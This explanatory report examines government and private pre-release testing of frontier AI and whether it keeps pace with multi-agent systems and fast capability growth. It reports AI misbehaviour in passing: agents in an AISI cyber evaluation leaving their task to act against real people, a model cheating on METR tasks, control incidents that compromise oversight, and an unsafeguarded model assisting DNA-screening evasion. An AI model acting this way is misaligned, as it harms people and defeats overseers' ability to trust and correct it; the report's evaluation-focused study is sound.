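# Can government testing before release keep pace with multi-agent AI, and what would independent evaluation need?

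## How governments test AI models before release

In a pre-release test, someone outside an AI company evaluates one of the company's models before the public can use it. The United States and the United Kingdom both set up government bodies for this work in 2023, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in the UK science department. Both rely on companies to share their models voluntarily. The two bodies developed their methods mostly for testing a single model that answers questions or works through a task on its own, but companies now also have models work in groups.

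### Models, agents and groups of agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Deciding which models qualify takes some guesswork. In its first year, the AI Security Institute looked for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, judging roughly by the computing power used to train them. The institute, which describes this method in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, acknowledged that it could miss other systems that pose risks.

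A model by itself takes in text or images and produces an answer. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The software that gives it those tools and a memory is called its harness. An agent's work is harder to evaluate than a single answer. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods for judging an agent that books flights checked only whether the final booking was right (La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). The agent may have made a serious mistake along the way that only the transcript, the full record of its steps, would show.

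A multi-agent system is several agents working at once that can affect one another through messages, shared files or a coordinator. Suppose a family asks such a system to plan a holiday. One agent looks for flights, another looks for hotels, and a coordinator puts the itinerary together. The flight agent picks an overnight flight and writes its departure date, 3 June, in a shared file. The hotel agent reads the file and books a room from 3 June, although the family arrives on 4 June. The flight is good and the room matches the date in the file. A tester who examined each agent separately could easily pass both, because the error arises in the information one agent passes to the other.

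### CAISI and AISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). An executive order had told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

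CAISI's mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai had put that model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) online for anyone to download, so CAISI could test it without an agreement, but only after the public had access to it.

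Responsibility for classified testing is less clear. CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, but a presidential order in June 2026 assigned classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, as Senator Budd (2026) noted in *CAISI Letter*. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that CAISI also lacked permanent legal standing. Lawmakers had drafted bills to provide it, but Congress had passed none.

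AISI has tested for a wider range of risks. In its first year it tested whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology or attack computer systems, whether they could manipulate beliefs, and whether they could act on their own in ways that limit human oversight. It also tested how well their safeguards held up. It changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025.

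Neither institute can compel a company to submit a model or stop it from releasing one. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that they were not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. A test also cannot certify a model as safe. AISI's early view was that the science was too young for that, and that an evaluation gives a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

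In September 2026 it became clear that AISI needs the companies' consent to test their models and, in practice, at least the tolerance of the US government. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. According to Bloomberg, as cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Trump administration had told both companies to hold the models back until American authorities judged them secure. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but AISI disclosed that Anthropic had not shared its Mythos 5.1 model with any organisation outside the United States. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country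 reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### From agreement to release

A test starts with an agreement, usually a memorandum of understanding. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*). They cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and experts from other agencies may take part. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that its 2024 partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

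Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, counting five and excluding Meta. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to combine tests done before and after release, and a two-day run of automated questions would count the same as a month of expert work. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

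AISI said in its first year that its staff decide and write down the methods, the scoring and the form of the results, and even draft the report, before they connect to the model. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder to change the question after seeing the results. Testers leave the exact prompts open because they can only tune them on the model itself.

The developer then gives the testers access to one or more versions of the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and adding separate filters, called classifiers, to block dangerous exchanges. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, a tester learns that the refusal works but not whether the model could have answered. Someone who later finds a way past the refusal will get whatever answer the model can give. AISI therefore wants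 access to a version that tries to help with any request, alongside the version meant for the public. It also wants to be able to turn safeguards on and off and train the model further, and it seeks guarantees that the developer will not log its test questions.

During the test period the evaluators combine several methods:

- Automated question sets are cheap and cover a lot of ground. CAISI's partner Scale AI built one of 600 chemistry questions and tried it on about 30 models, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes. Models got about half the questions right, the best about two thirds. They mostly went on to answer even where they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose.
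- Agent tasks put the model in a harness and give it a goal, for instance to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system.
- In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, which goes deeper but usually means trying each scenario only once.
- Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

Testers also have to get the model to show the most it can do, which evaluators call elicitation. They rewrite prompts, add tools, train the model on similar tasks or work around its safeguards. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most that a determined user might get from a model. But tuning a model on the test questions makes it look more capable than it is, so AISI keeps its practice tasks separate from the ones it scores.

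AISI's early plan was to begin with automated checks, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including quality control and reporting. A worrying result would lead to another one to two weeks of tailored work, and a large jump in capability would justify several weeks of full expert testing. AISI called this plan an ideal and did not claim that it always had the time.

The findings go privately to the developer, which can still change the model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives the dates of one such exchange between OpenAI and SecureBio, a private evaluator of biological risks. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026, and SecureBio sent preliminary findings four days later. With the classifiers switched off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders, while earlier pre-release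 versions had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one with classifiers off refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio's summary became public on 2 December.

This was close to the best case for a voluntary test, since the evaluator found a specific fault in four days and the developer fixed it before release. But SecureBio had only a week with the updated versions, and OpenAI had only four days with the final report. The production version's classifiers had already been making it refuse the same requests, so the fix added a second safeguard to one that was working. OpenAI controlled the release decision throughout.

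### Private evaluators

SecureBio is one of several independent evaluators outside government, whose findings the developer does not control. METR, a non-profit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for signs that a model deceives people or pursues aims its developers did not intend. Irregular, a security company, tests how well models can attack computer systems. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI used SecureBio, Irregular and AISI as outside testers for GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can still restrict what private evaluators see, or choose not to use them, as the Associated Press observed.

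### Tests, audits and investigations

All the testing described so far examines what a particular version of a model can do, and what it refuses to do, under conditions the tester sets. An audit examines the company. An auditor might check whether staff review alarms from their monitoring, or whether managers follow their own rules on when to halt a training run. A model can do well in tests even if its developer runs it with poor controls. An embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, can cover both the model and the company.

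An investigation examines an event after something has gone wrong. In October 2026 three American agencies, including CAISI, published ten voluntary practices for such cases, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies defined a control incident as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or human oversight. They advised companies to have outside auditors assess their controls before any incident, and to preserve model weights and test environments afterwards so that investigators can examine them.

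During a cyber evaluation run by the AI Security Institute (AISI), agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported this in August 2026, paused its highest-risk cyber tests and changed its controls, and was ready to resume most evaluation work by the start of October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The fault lay partly in the testing arrangements, which no score for the model would have revealed.

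### Time, and the thing tested

Whether pre-release testing can keep pace depends partly on whether the tests finish in time to affect a decision. SecureBio could work in under three weeks because its tests already existed. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest cyber test. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The public release may also be too late a deadline. AISI wrote in October that risks now emerge while a developer is still building the model. A test that only has to finish before launch can miss that period.

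Tests before release may also fail to measure the system that people will use. AISI ran Zero Energy with the cyber safeguards disabled, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public deployment, where safeguards are engaged. The simulated network also had no human defenders. AISI still considered the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, because it suspected they could do more than it had managed to show. After release, customers connect a model to their own tools and data, and some run many copies together in a harness that the testers may never have seen. Testing a single agent faster would do little to make the tested system more like the ones customers use.

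## How adding agents adds capability

A company that can run one copy of a model can usually run hundreds, and together they may finish work that one copy could not. Extra agents can help in four ways. They can attempt the same problem repeatedly, so that only one attempt needs to succeed. They can divide a job that is too long for one agent. They can share findings, so that others don't repeat a search or a mistake. They can also check one another's work. Everything except repeated attempts requires coordination, and reading messages leaves agents less time for the task. Researchers have therefore measured large gains from extra agents on some tasks and large losses on others.

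### Repeated attempts

Suppose that one agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and that *n* agents try it independently. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If one agent solves a task 5% of the time, eight such agents have a 34% chance of at least one success, and 32 have about an 81% chance, even though the model is no better.

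The formula only helps if someone can recognise a right answer. Thirty-two attempts at *p* = 0.05 produce 1.6 right answers on average, but a person who picked one at random would be right only 5% of the time. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, but nobody can check a market forecast on the day it is made.

The attempts also have to be independent, and copies of one model tend to fail in the same places. A model with an average score of 5% might solve every task one time in twenty, or it might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the others, in which case 32 attempts would leave the score at 5%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a mathematical model between these extremes, in which the agents all succeed or fail together with some probability and otherwise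 act independently. If that probability is one half, the 81% in the example falls to about 43%, and adding more agents can't raise it above 52.5%. Readers can't tell from an average alone which case applies, but they could from the results of repeated runs on each task.

### Dividing a large job

Repeated attempts do little for a job that no single agent has time to finish. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested how far a team can get by splitting such a job up. In most existing harnesses a coordinating agent hands out the work and collects the results, so the team can only grow as far as the coordinator can keep up. Agensh, which the group built at Microsoft Research, has no coordinator. Every agent gets the same instructions and repeats five steps:

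1. It reads the goal, the current state of the project and the other agents' notes.
2. It chooses a sub-task and posts a claim to it, settling any overlap by direct message.
3. It works on its own copy of the code and posts findings that may help others.
4. It checks its result, in this case by comparing it with the program the team is trying to reproduce.
5. It merges the result into the shared version and goes back to the first step.

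The notes have labels, including one for approaches that failed. According to the instructions, notes with this label are the most valuable because they stop other agents from spending time on the same idea.

The test came from ProgramBench, a set of 200 software tasks. In each task, agents get a finished program that they can run but whose code they cannot read, and they must write a new program that behaves the same way, without internet access. Hidden tests measure how closely the new program matches the original. Zhan and colleagues used the five hardest tasks, which include the video tool FFmpeg, the programming language PHP and the document converter pandoc. Every agent ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and every team had six hours.

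A single agent passed an average of 19.31% of the tests across the five tasks. Eight agents passed 20.68%, 32 passed 26.52% and 128 passed 28.78%. On pandoc alone, the pass rate rose from 33.89% with one agent to 50.94% with 128 and 55.06% with 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added an average of about 2.4 percentage points on pandoc up to 128 agents, and about 1.4 points from 128 to 1,024. Adding agents still helped beyond 128, but each doubling helped less.

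Zhan and colleagues ran their largest test, with 1,024 agents, only on Pandoc. That was also a favourable choice, because Pandoc gained 17 points between one agent and 128, while the other four tasks gained about 7.6 points on average.

The researchers held the time fixed at six hours, but not the computing power. They started one agent every 30 seconds for the first hour and one every three seconds after that. On that schedule, the single agent had six hours of working time, the team of 128 had about 700 agent-hours, and the team of 1,024 had about 4,800. One agent would need about 200 days to work that long, and nobody knows what it would score by then. The experiment therefore shows what a team can do by a deadline, but not that a team uses computing power better than one agent. To keep the single agent working for the full six hours, the researchers set up a prompt that told it to continue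 whenever it stopped early.

Each team size has only one reported score, with no repeated runs or error bars. The rise from one agent to 128 is large and appears broadly across five tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But the four-point gain from 128 to 1,024 agents is on a single task, and much of it could easily be chance.

Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests after half an hour, although only about 60 of them had started by then. Eight agents first reached that level at the 90-minute check, and the single agent stayed below it for the first two hours.

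The transcripts also show agents checking each other's work. With 32 agents working on PHP, several had approved a piece of code when another found a case that broke it. They withdrew their approval, the agent that wrote the code fixed the fault, and the others reviewed it again. In the team of 128, agents began to choose reviewers who had relevant experience. In the team of 1,024, some specialised in merging other agents' code. Nobody had assigned these roles. But these are selected episodes, and the researchers did not measure how much the checking contributed to the score.

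### Sharing what agents find

Agensh does not show how much of the gain came from cooperation and how much from having more agents. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in an experiment at Meta. Its harness, ScaleMAS, gives agents a shared message store where they can post results, cite earlier messages they used, and search for what others have found. A search returns only a few messages, favouring those that other agents have cited, so no agent has to read more as the team grows.

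The researchers ran four agents in three setups. In one, the agents could read one another's messages. In another, each agent had a store but could read only its own messages. The third had no store. All the agents used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model.

| Task | Shared store | Private stores | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Mathematical proof (FATE-M) | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
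| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Finding contradictions in documents | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

The difference between the shared and private columns is the gain from agents reading one another's messages. It makes up about half or more of the total gain over agents with no store. Much of the rest came from giving each agent a searchable record of its own work, which involves no teamwork. On software repair, the four sharing agents matched eight agents working separately and used about half as many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes).

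In web research, Qi and colleagues also counted the correct answers that relied on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened. These made up 9% of correct answers with two agents and 24% with eight.

The gains continued further on some tasks than on others. Mathematical proof improved from 24% with one agent to 56% with sixteen, then levelled off just below 60%. The search for contradictions, where agents compare passages scattered across a large set of documents, improved with every doubling of the number of agents, from 4.1% with one to 50.9% with 128.

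Whether adding agents helped depended just as much on the harness. In multi-agent debate, every agent reads what every other agent has written. Going from two to sixteen agents used almost nine times as many tokens on the web research task, and accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%. In another harness, DeLM, all agents read a common noticeboard. Neither method found more than 7% of the contradictions at any size up to 128 agents. Agensh, which took the idea for its shared notes from DeLM, did work, but it had a far stronger model, a different kind of task and a tool for searching older notes. A team that fails in one harness may therefore do well in another, and a tester who has tried only one harness has learned little about the upper limit of the team's capability.

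### The same budget for one agent or several

The comparison changes when a team must share the budget a single agent would get. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison across 260 combinations of model, task and team design. They used six sets of agent tasks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and teams of up to four agents. Some teams had a coordinator, some exchanged messages as equals, and some did both. In others, the agents worked separately and a program combined their outputs.

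On average, the teams did about as well as single agents, with a difference of −0.3%, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On PlanCraft, which requires agents to craft objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

The transcripts suggest why. On the financial questions, three agents could work at the same time, one studying news and regulation, another reading company filings, and a third looking at the effect on operations. To craft an object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team had one agent check the recipe and another check the inventory, although the crafting agent could easily have checked both itself, and the messages used up part of the budget.

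The clearest general pattern Kim and colleagues found was that teams stopped helping once a single agent did well on its own. In the equation they fitted to the results, the benefit of adding agents (on a logarithmic scale) is 0.040 − 0.236*b*, where *b* is the single agent's success rate in standardised units. This reaches zero at *b* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. That figure is a rough estimate, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 term runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The equation explained about 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. Still, the direction makes sense, because an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves little for a team to add, and the team still spends computation on messages.

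The researchers also concluded that teams do badly on tasks with many tools because each agent gets a smaller share of the budget for using them. Teams did use more tokens than a single agent, between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many for the same performance, depending on the design. The evidence that this lowered success on tool-heavy tasks is weaker. On office work with 16 tools, team results ranged from 11% below the single agent's to 6% above. In the fitted equation, the link between efficiency and the number of tools is significant but negative. Taken literally, this means efficiency mattered less when there were more tools, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation.

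Errors can also spread through a team. Kim and colleagues used the transcripts to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. They put it at 17.2 times the single-agent level for agents that worked separately, and 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the results. The rate of failed tasks rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3, and the error measure had no significant effect once the equation included the other kinds of coordination overhead.

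Liu and colleagues offer a theory of when a team should beat a single agent on the same budget. In a simple case, agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right slightly more often than chance. They vote in groups of three, the results go into another vote of three, and so on. If their errors are independent and their messages arrive intact, each round multiplies the margin over chance by 1.5. If the three agents succeed or fail together half the time, the factor is only 1.25. If the errors are independent but the messages preserve only 60% of the margin, the factor is 0.9, so each added round brings the answer closer to chance.

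The alternative is to give one agent three times the computing power. In the theory, this multiplies its margin by $3^{\beta}$, where β measures how well the agent uses extra computation. With β = 0.3, the factor is 1.39. A team with independent errors would beat the single agent because its factor is 1.5, but a team whose members fail together half the time would lose. Large teams cannot avoid the problem by sending everything to one agent at the top, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Liu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations, not on real agents. The voting example also leaves out the gain from splitting a job into parts, which was the main attraction in Agensh.

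Experiments with a fixed budget help show whether a team of agents is worth its cost to a user who pays for each token. A government or company with plenty of money and a deadline will care what the team can finish by then, even if it wastes most of its computing power, and fixed-time experiments measure that. Pre-release testers who want to find the most a model could do have to consider this second kind of user as well.

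### Coordinators and mixed teams

The choice of coordinator can matter as much as the number of agents. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could each direct the same pool of helper models on 400 problems. The coordinators could not use tools or solve the problems themselves, so they had to divide the work, choose the helpers and combine the results. The weakest coordinator, Qwen3-30B, averaged 25%, and the strongest, GPT-5.4, averaged 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24% when it worked alone and 33% when it directed others, although as coordinator it could also use other models.

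Coordinators did worst at combining the results, according to the language model that Gao and colleagues used to grade the process. Running more helpers at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number, presumably because its helpers spent less time waiting or repeating work.

Agents in a team may also come from different companies. Hanjie, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Wealth of Agents* by having models act as developers and build 54 specialised agents. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and working with images, sound and files, the best specialist scored 35% on its own. A coordinator that split up each question and sent the parts to suitable specialists scored 70%. A fairer comparison is the best system from a single simulated developer, which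 was also a team and scored 67% at more than twice the coordinated system's cost.

The combination depended on the coordinating system knowing what each agent was good at. When it had only the developers' own descriptions, which were often too favourable, it scored 61%. On SealQA, which consists almost entirely of web searches, specialists had little to add, and splitting up the questions gave worse answers at a higher cost than sending each question to one system. Real developers may also behave differently from simulated ones. But if customers do combine agents this way, no single developer will have the finished system to submit for testing before release.

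### How many agents companies run

The largest team of agents a developer has described is the one OpenAI used for a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had on the order of 10,000 agents working at the same time, and reached it about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

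All four sources of gain probably contributed. Separate groups tried different versions of the problem and different approaches, and agents could message others in their group. Afterwards, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI's staff also played a large part in the result. They moved agents over from other problems, gave them the solution to a related problem, and replaced the model with a better version during the run. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

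OpenAI published no comparison with a smaller team, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the new model would have solved the problem with far fewer than 10,000 agents. The related problem, which concerns fluids without viscosity, took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours.

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the figure at more than 30,000. Neither article describes the agents as a single team with a common goal, so the figure is more like a company's headcount than the size of one project.

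| Work | Agents at once | How the agents cooperated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a compiler with Claude | 16 | Shared code, with locks on tasks | Zhan and colleagues |
| OpenAI's work on fluids without viscosity | Nearly 100 | Worked on the problem together | OpenAI |
| Agensh on pandoc | 1,024 | Shared code, notes and messages | Zhan and colleagues |
| OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | Messages within the group | OpenAI |
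| Anthropic's main internal platform | About 30,000 | Not reported as one team | Mint |

Agents that merely run at the same time can still affect one another, for instance by changing the same code. According to Mint, Anthropic said its monitoring was meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. The number of agents running does not show how often they affect one another. To find that out, an evaluator would need to know which agents can exchange messages, which files they share and who acts on their results.

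### What a single-agent score can predict

Adding agents is most likely to help when a task divides into parts that agents can do separately, when a single agent often fails, and when there is a reliable way to tell a good result from a bad one. It is likely to waste effort or do harm when each step depends on the one before, or when all the agents make the same mistake. Even a suitable task can go badly if the harness makes every agent read everything the others write.

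A single-agent score contains little of this information. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, single agents succeeded at 57% of the crafting tasks and 35% of the financial ones. With the same budget, teams of agents scored between 17% and 35% on crafting, and the best kind of team scored 63% on finance. A tester who saw only the single-agent scores would have thought the models better at crafting and missed this reversal.

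An agent's own score also doesn't show what it would add to a group. Hanjie and colleagues tested a pool of agents built for web search on the more varied GAIA questions, where the pool scored 40.4%. They then had a simulated developer build one more agent to fill the gaps in the pool. That agent answered only 19.1% of the questions by itself, but adding it raised the pool's score to 53.2%.

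## How fast capability grows against how long testing takes

Testers can fall behind AI developers because they get too little time with each new model, or because they still use tests written for much weaker ones. How far behind they fall depends on how fast models improve. Evaluators usually express that speed as a doubling time, the time a measured capability takes to double.

### Measuring progress in hours of human work

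The best-known doubling times come from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on a set of software tasks. Each model then tries every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time on a logarithmic scale, and takes the horizon to be the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model may finish in minutes.

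In that first study, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives the doubling time at that point as about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

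These figures are less precise than they look. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, had a horizon of 40 minutes, and Opus 4.6 followed 14 months later. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, the rough doubling time was 3.4 months. A horizon of 5 hours would make it 4.8 months, and 66 hours would make it 2.1 months. METR's trend is steadier than this comparison of two models because METR fits it to many. But the best evidence of the current rate comes from the newest models, which METR measures least well.

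AISI uses a similar method for cybersecurity, with tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success, a stricter standard that gives shorter times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for this horizon fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

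AISI also applied the 80% standard to METR's software results since late 2024 and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. Four months is therefore a reasonable central figure, with 89 days as a faster case.

To compare models from different years, AISI gives each one a simple harness and only 2.5 million tokens per task. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it has allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. The trend shows how fast models improve under fixed conditions, but it understates what they can do with more tokens.

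### Days or weeks with each model

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch and often have only days to work. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. AISI and Apollo Research got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release in November 2026.

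The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Among the three disclosed cases, only METR had that long, but three cases can't establish what is typical.

Testers also lose some of this time. Brundage and colleagues describe tight limits on how often testers may query a model, faults that appear only after a test has run for hours, and updates that invalidate earlier results. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. They can use their existing tests to look for obvious problems.

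A longer testing window has its own drawback, because the developer may change the model before release. AISI published results for one version of Mythos Preview, then received a newer version that completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. No model had completed the second before. Anyone relying on the earlier results would have underestimated the newer version, which had the same name.

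Releasing a model in stages can give testers more time before most people can use it. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners and planned a general release in the following weeks, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). How much this helps depends on whether testers can keep working during the preview and whether the developer would delay the wider release if they found a problem.

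Other results arrive only after release. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may take some time to measure a public model or may skip it. Its November update came eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

### Months to build a test

New tests take much longer to build than the time developers usually give testers to run them. AISI's simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to build. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At that rate, about six more would arrive while it built one such test.

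METR's first set of tasks dates from March 2025 and its larger set from January 2026. The November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The updates came about ten months apart, but METR's staff also did other work in that time, so the gaps show how often the tests changed rather than how long they took to build.

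The tasks METR introduced in January were already close to the limit of what they could measure. To measure a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 came out in February and solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which is why the upper end of its interval was so high. By May, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

AISI ran into the same problem. Only six of its cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth after AISI removed the token limit.

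On AISI's trend, these tasks should have stayed useful for much longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Getting from 16 minutes to 12 hours takes about five and a half doublings, or almost 26 months at 4.7 months each. Models got there in less than a year. A tester who plans new tests around the average rate of progress can easily be a year late when a model improves faster than that.

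Cheating makes the limit harder to see. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its June release, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these numbers robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, or over 18 months of progress at a four-month doubling time, so the scoring rule mattered more here than any plausible delay in testing.

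Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, and measuring human performance on them becomes expensive. If horizons double every four months, each task needs to be eight times longer for the set to last another year. AISI's longest task would then take 96 hours, or more than two working weeks for each expert who attempts it. If horizons double every 89 days, tasks need to be 17 times longer, and the same task would take about five working weeks.

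AI might eventually help testers catch up, but so far METR has found little sign that it helps with designing tests. When METR had models propose new evaluations, its staff judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America. The same article mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If both findings hold up, AI currently helps developers more than it helps testers.

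### The cost of a delay

If a capability doubles every *D* months, then over a delay of *T* months it grows by a factor of

$$2^{T/D}$$

The table gives this factor for several delays, using METR's 89 days, the central figure of four months, and the seven months from METR's first study.

| Delay | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
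| Three weeks | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Five months (building Zero Energy) | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Six months | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Ten months (between METR's sets of tasks) | 11 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
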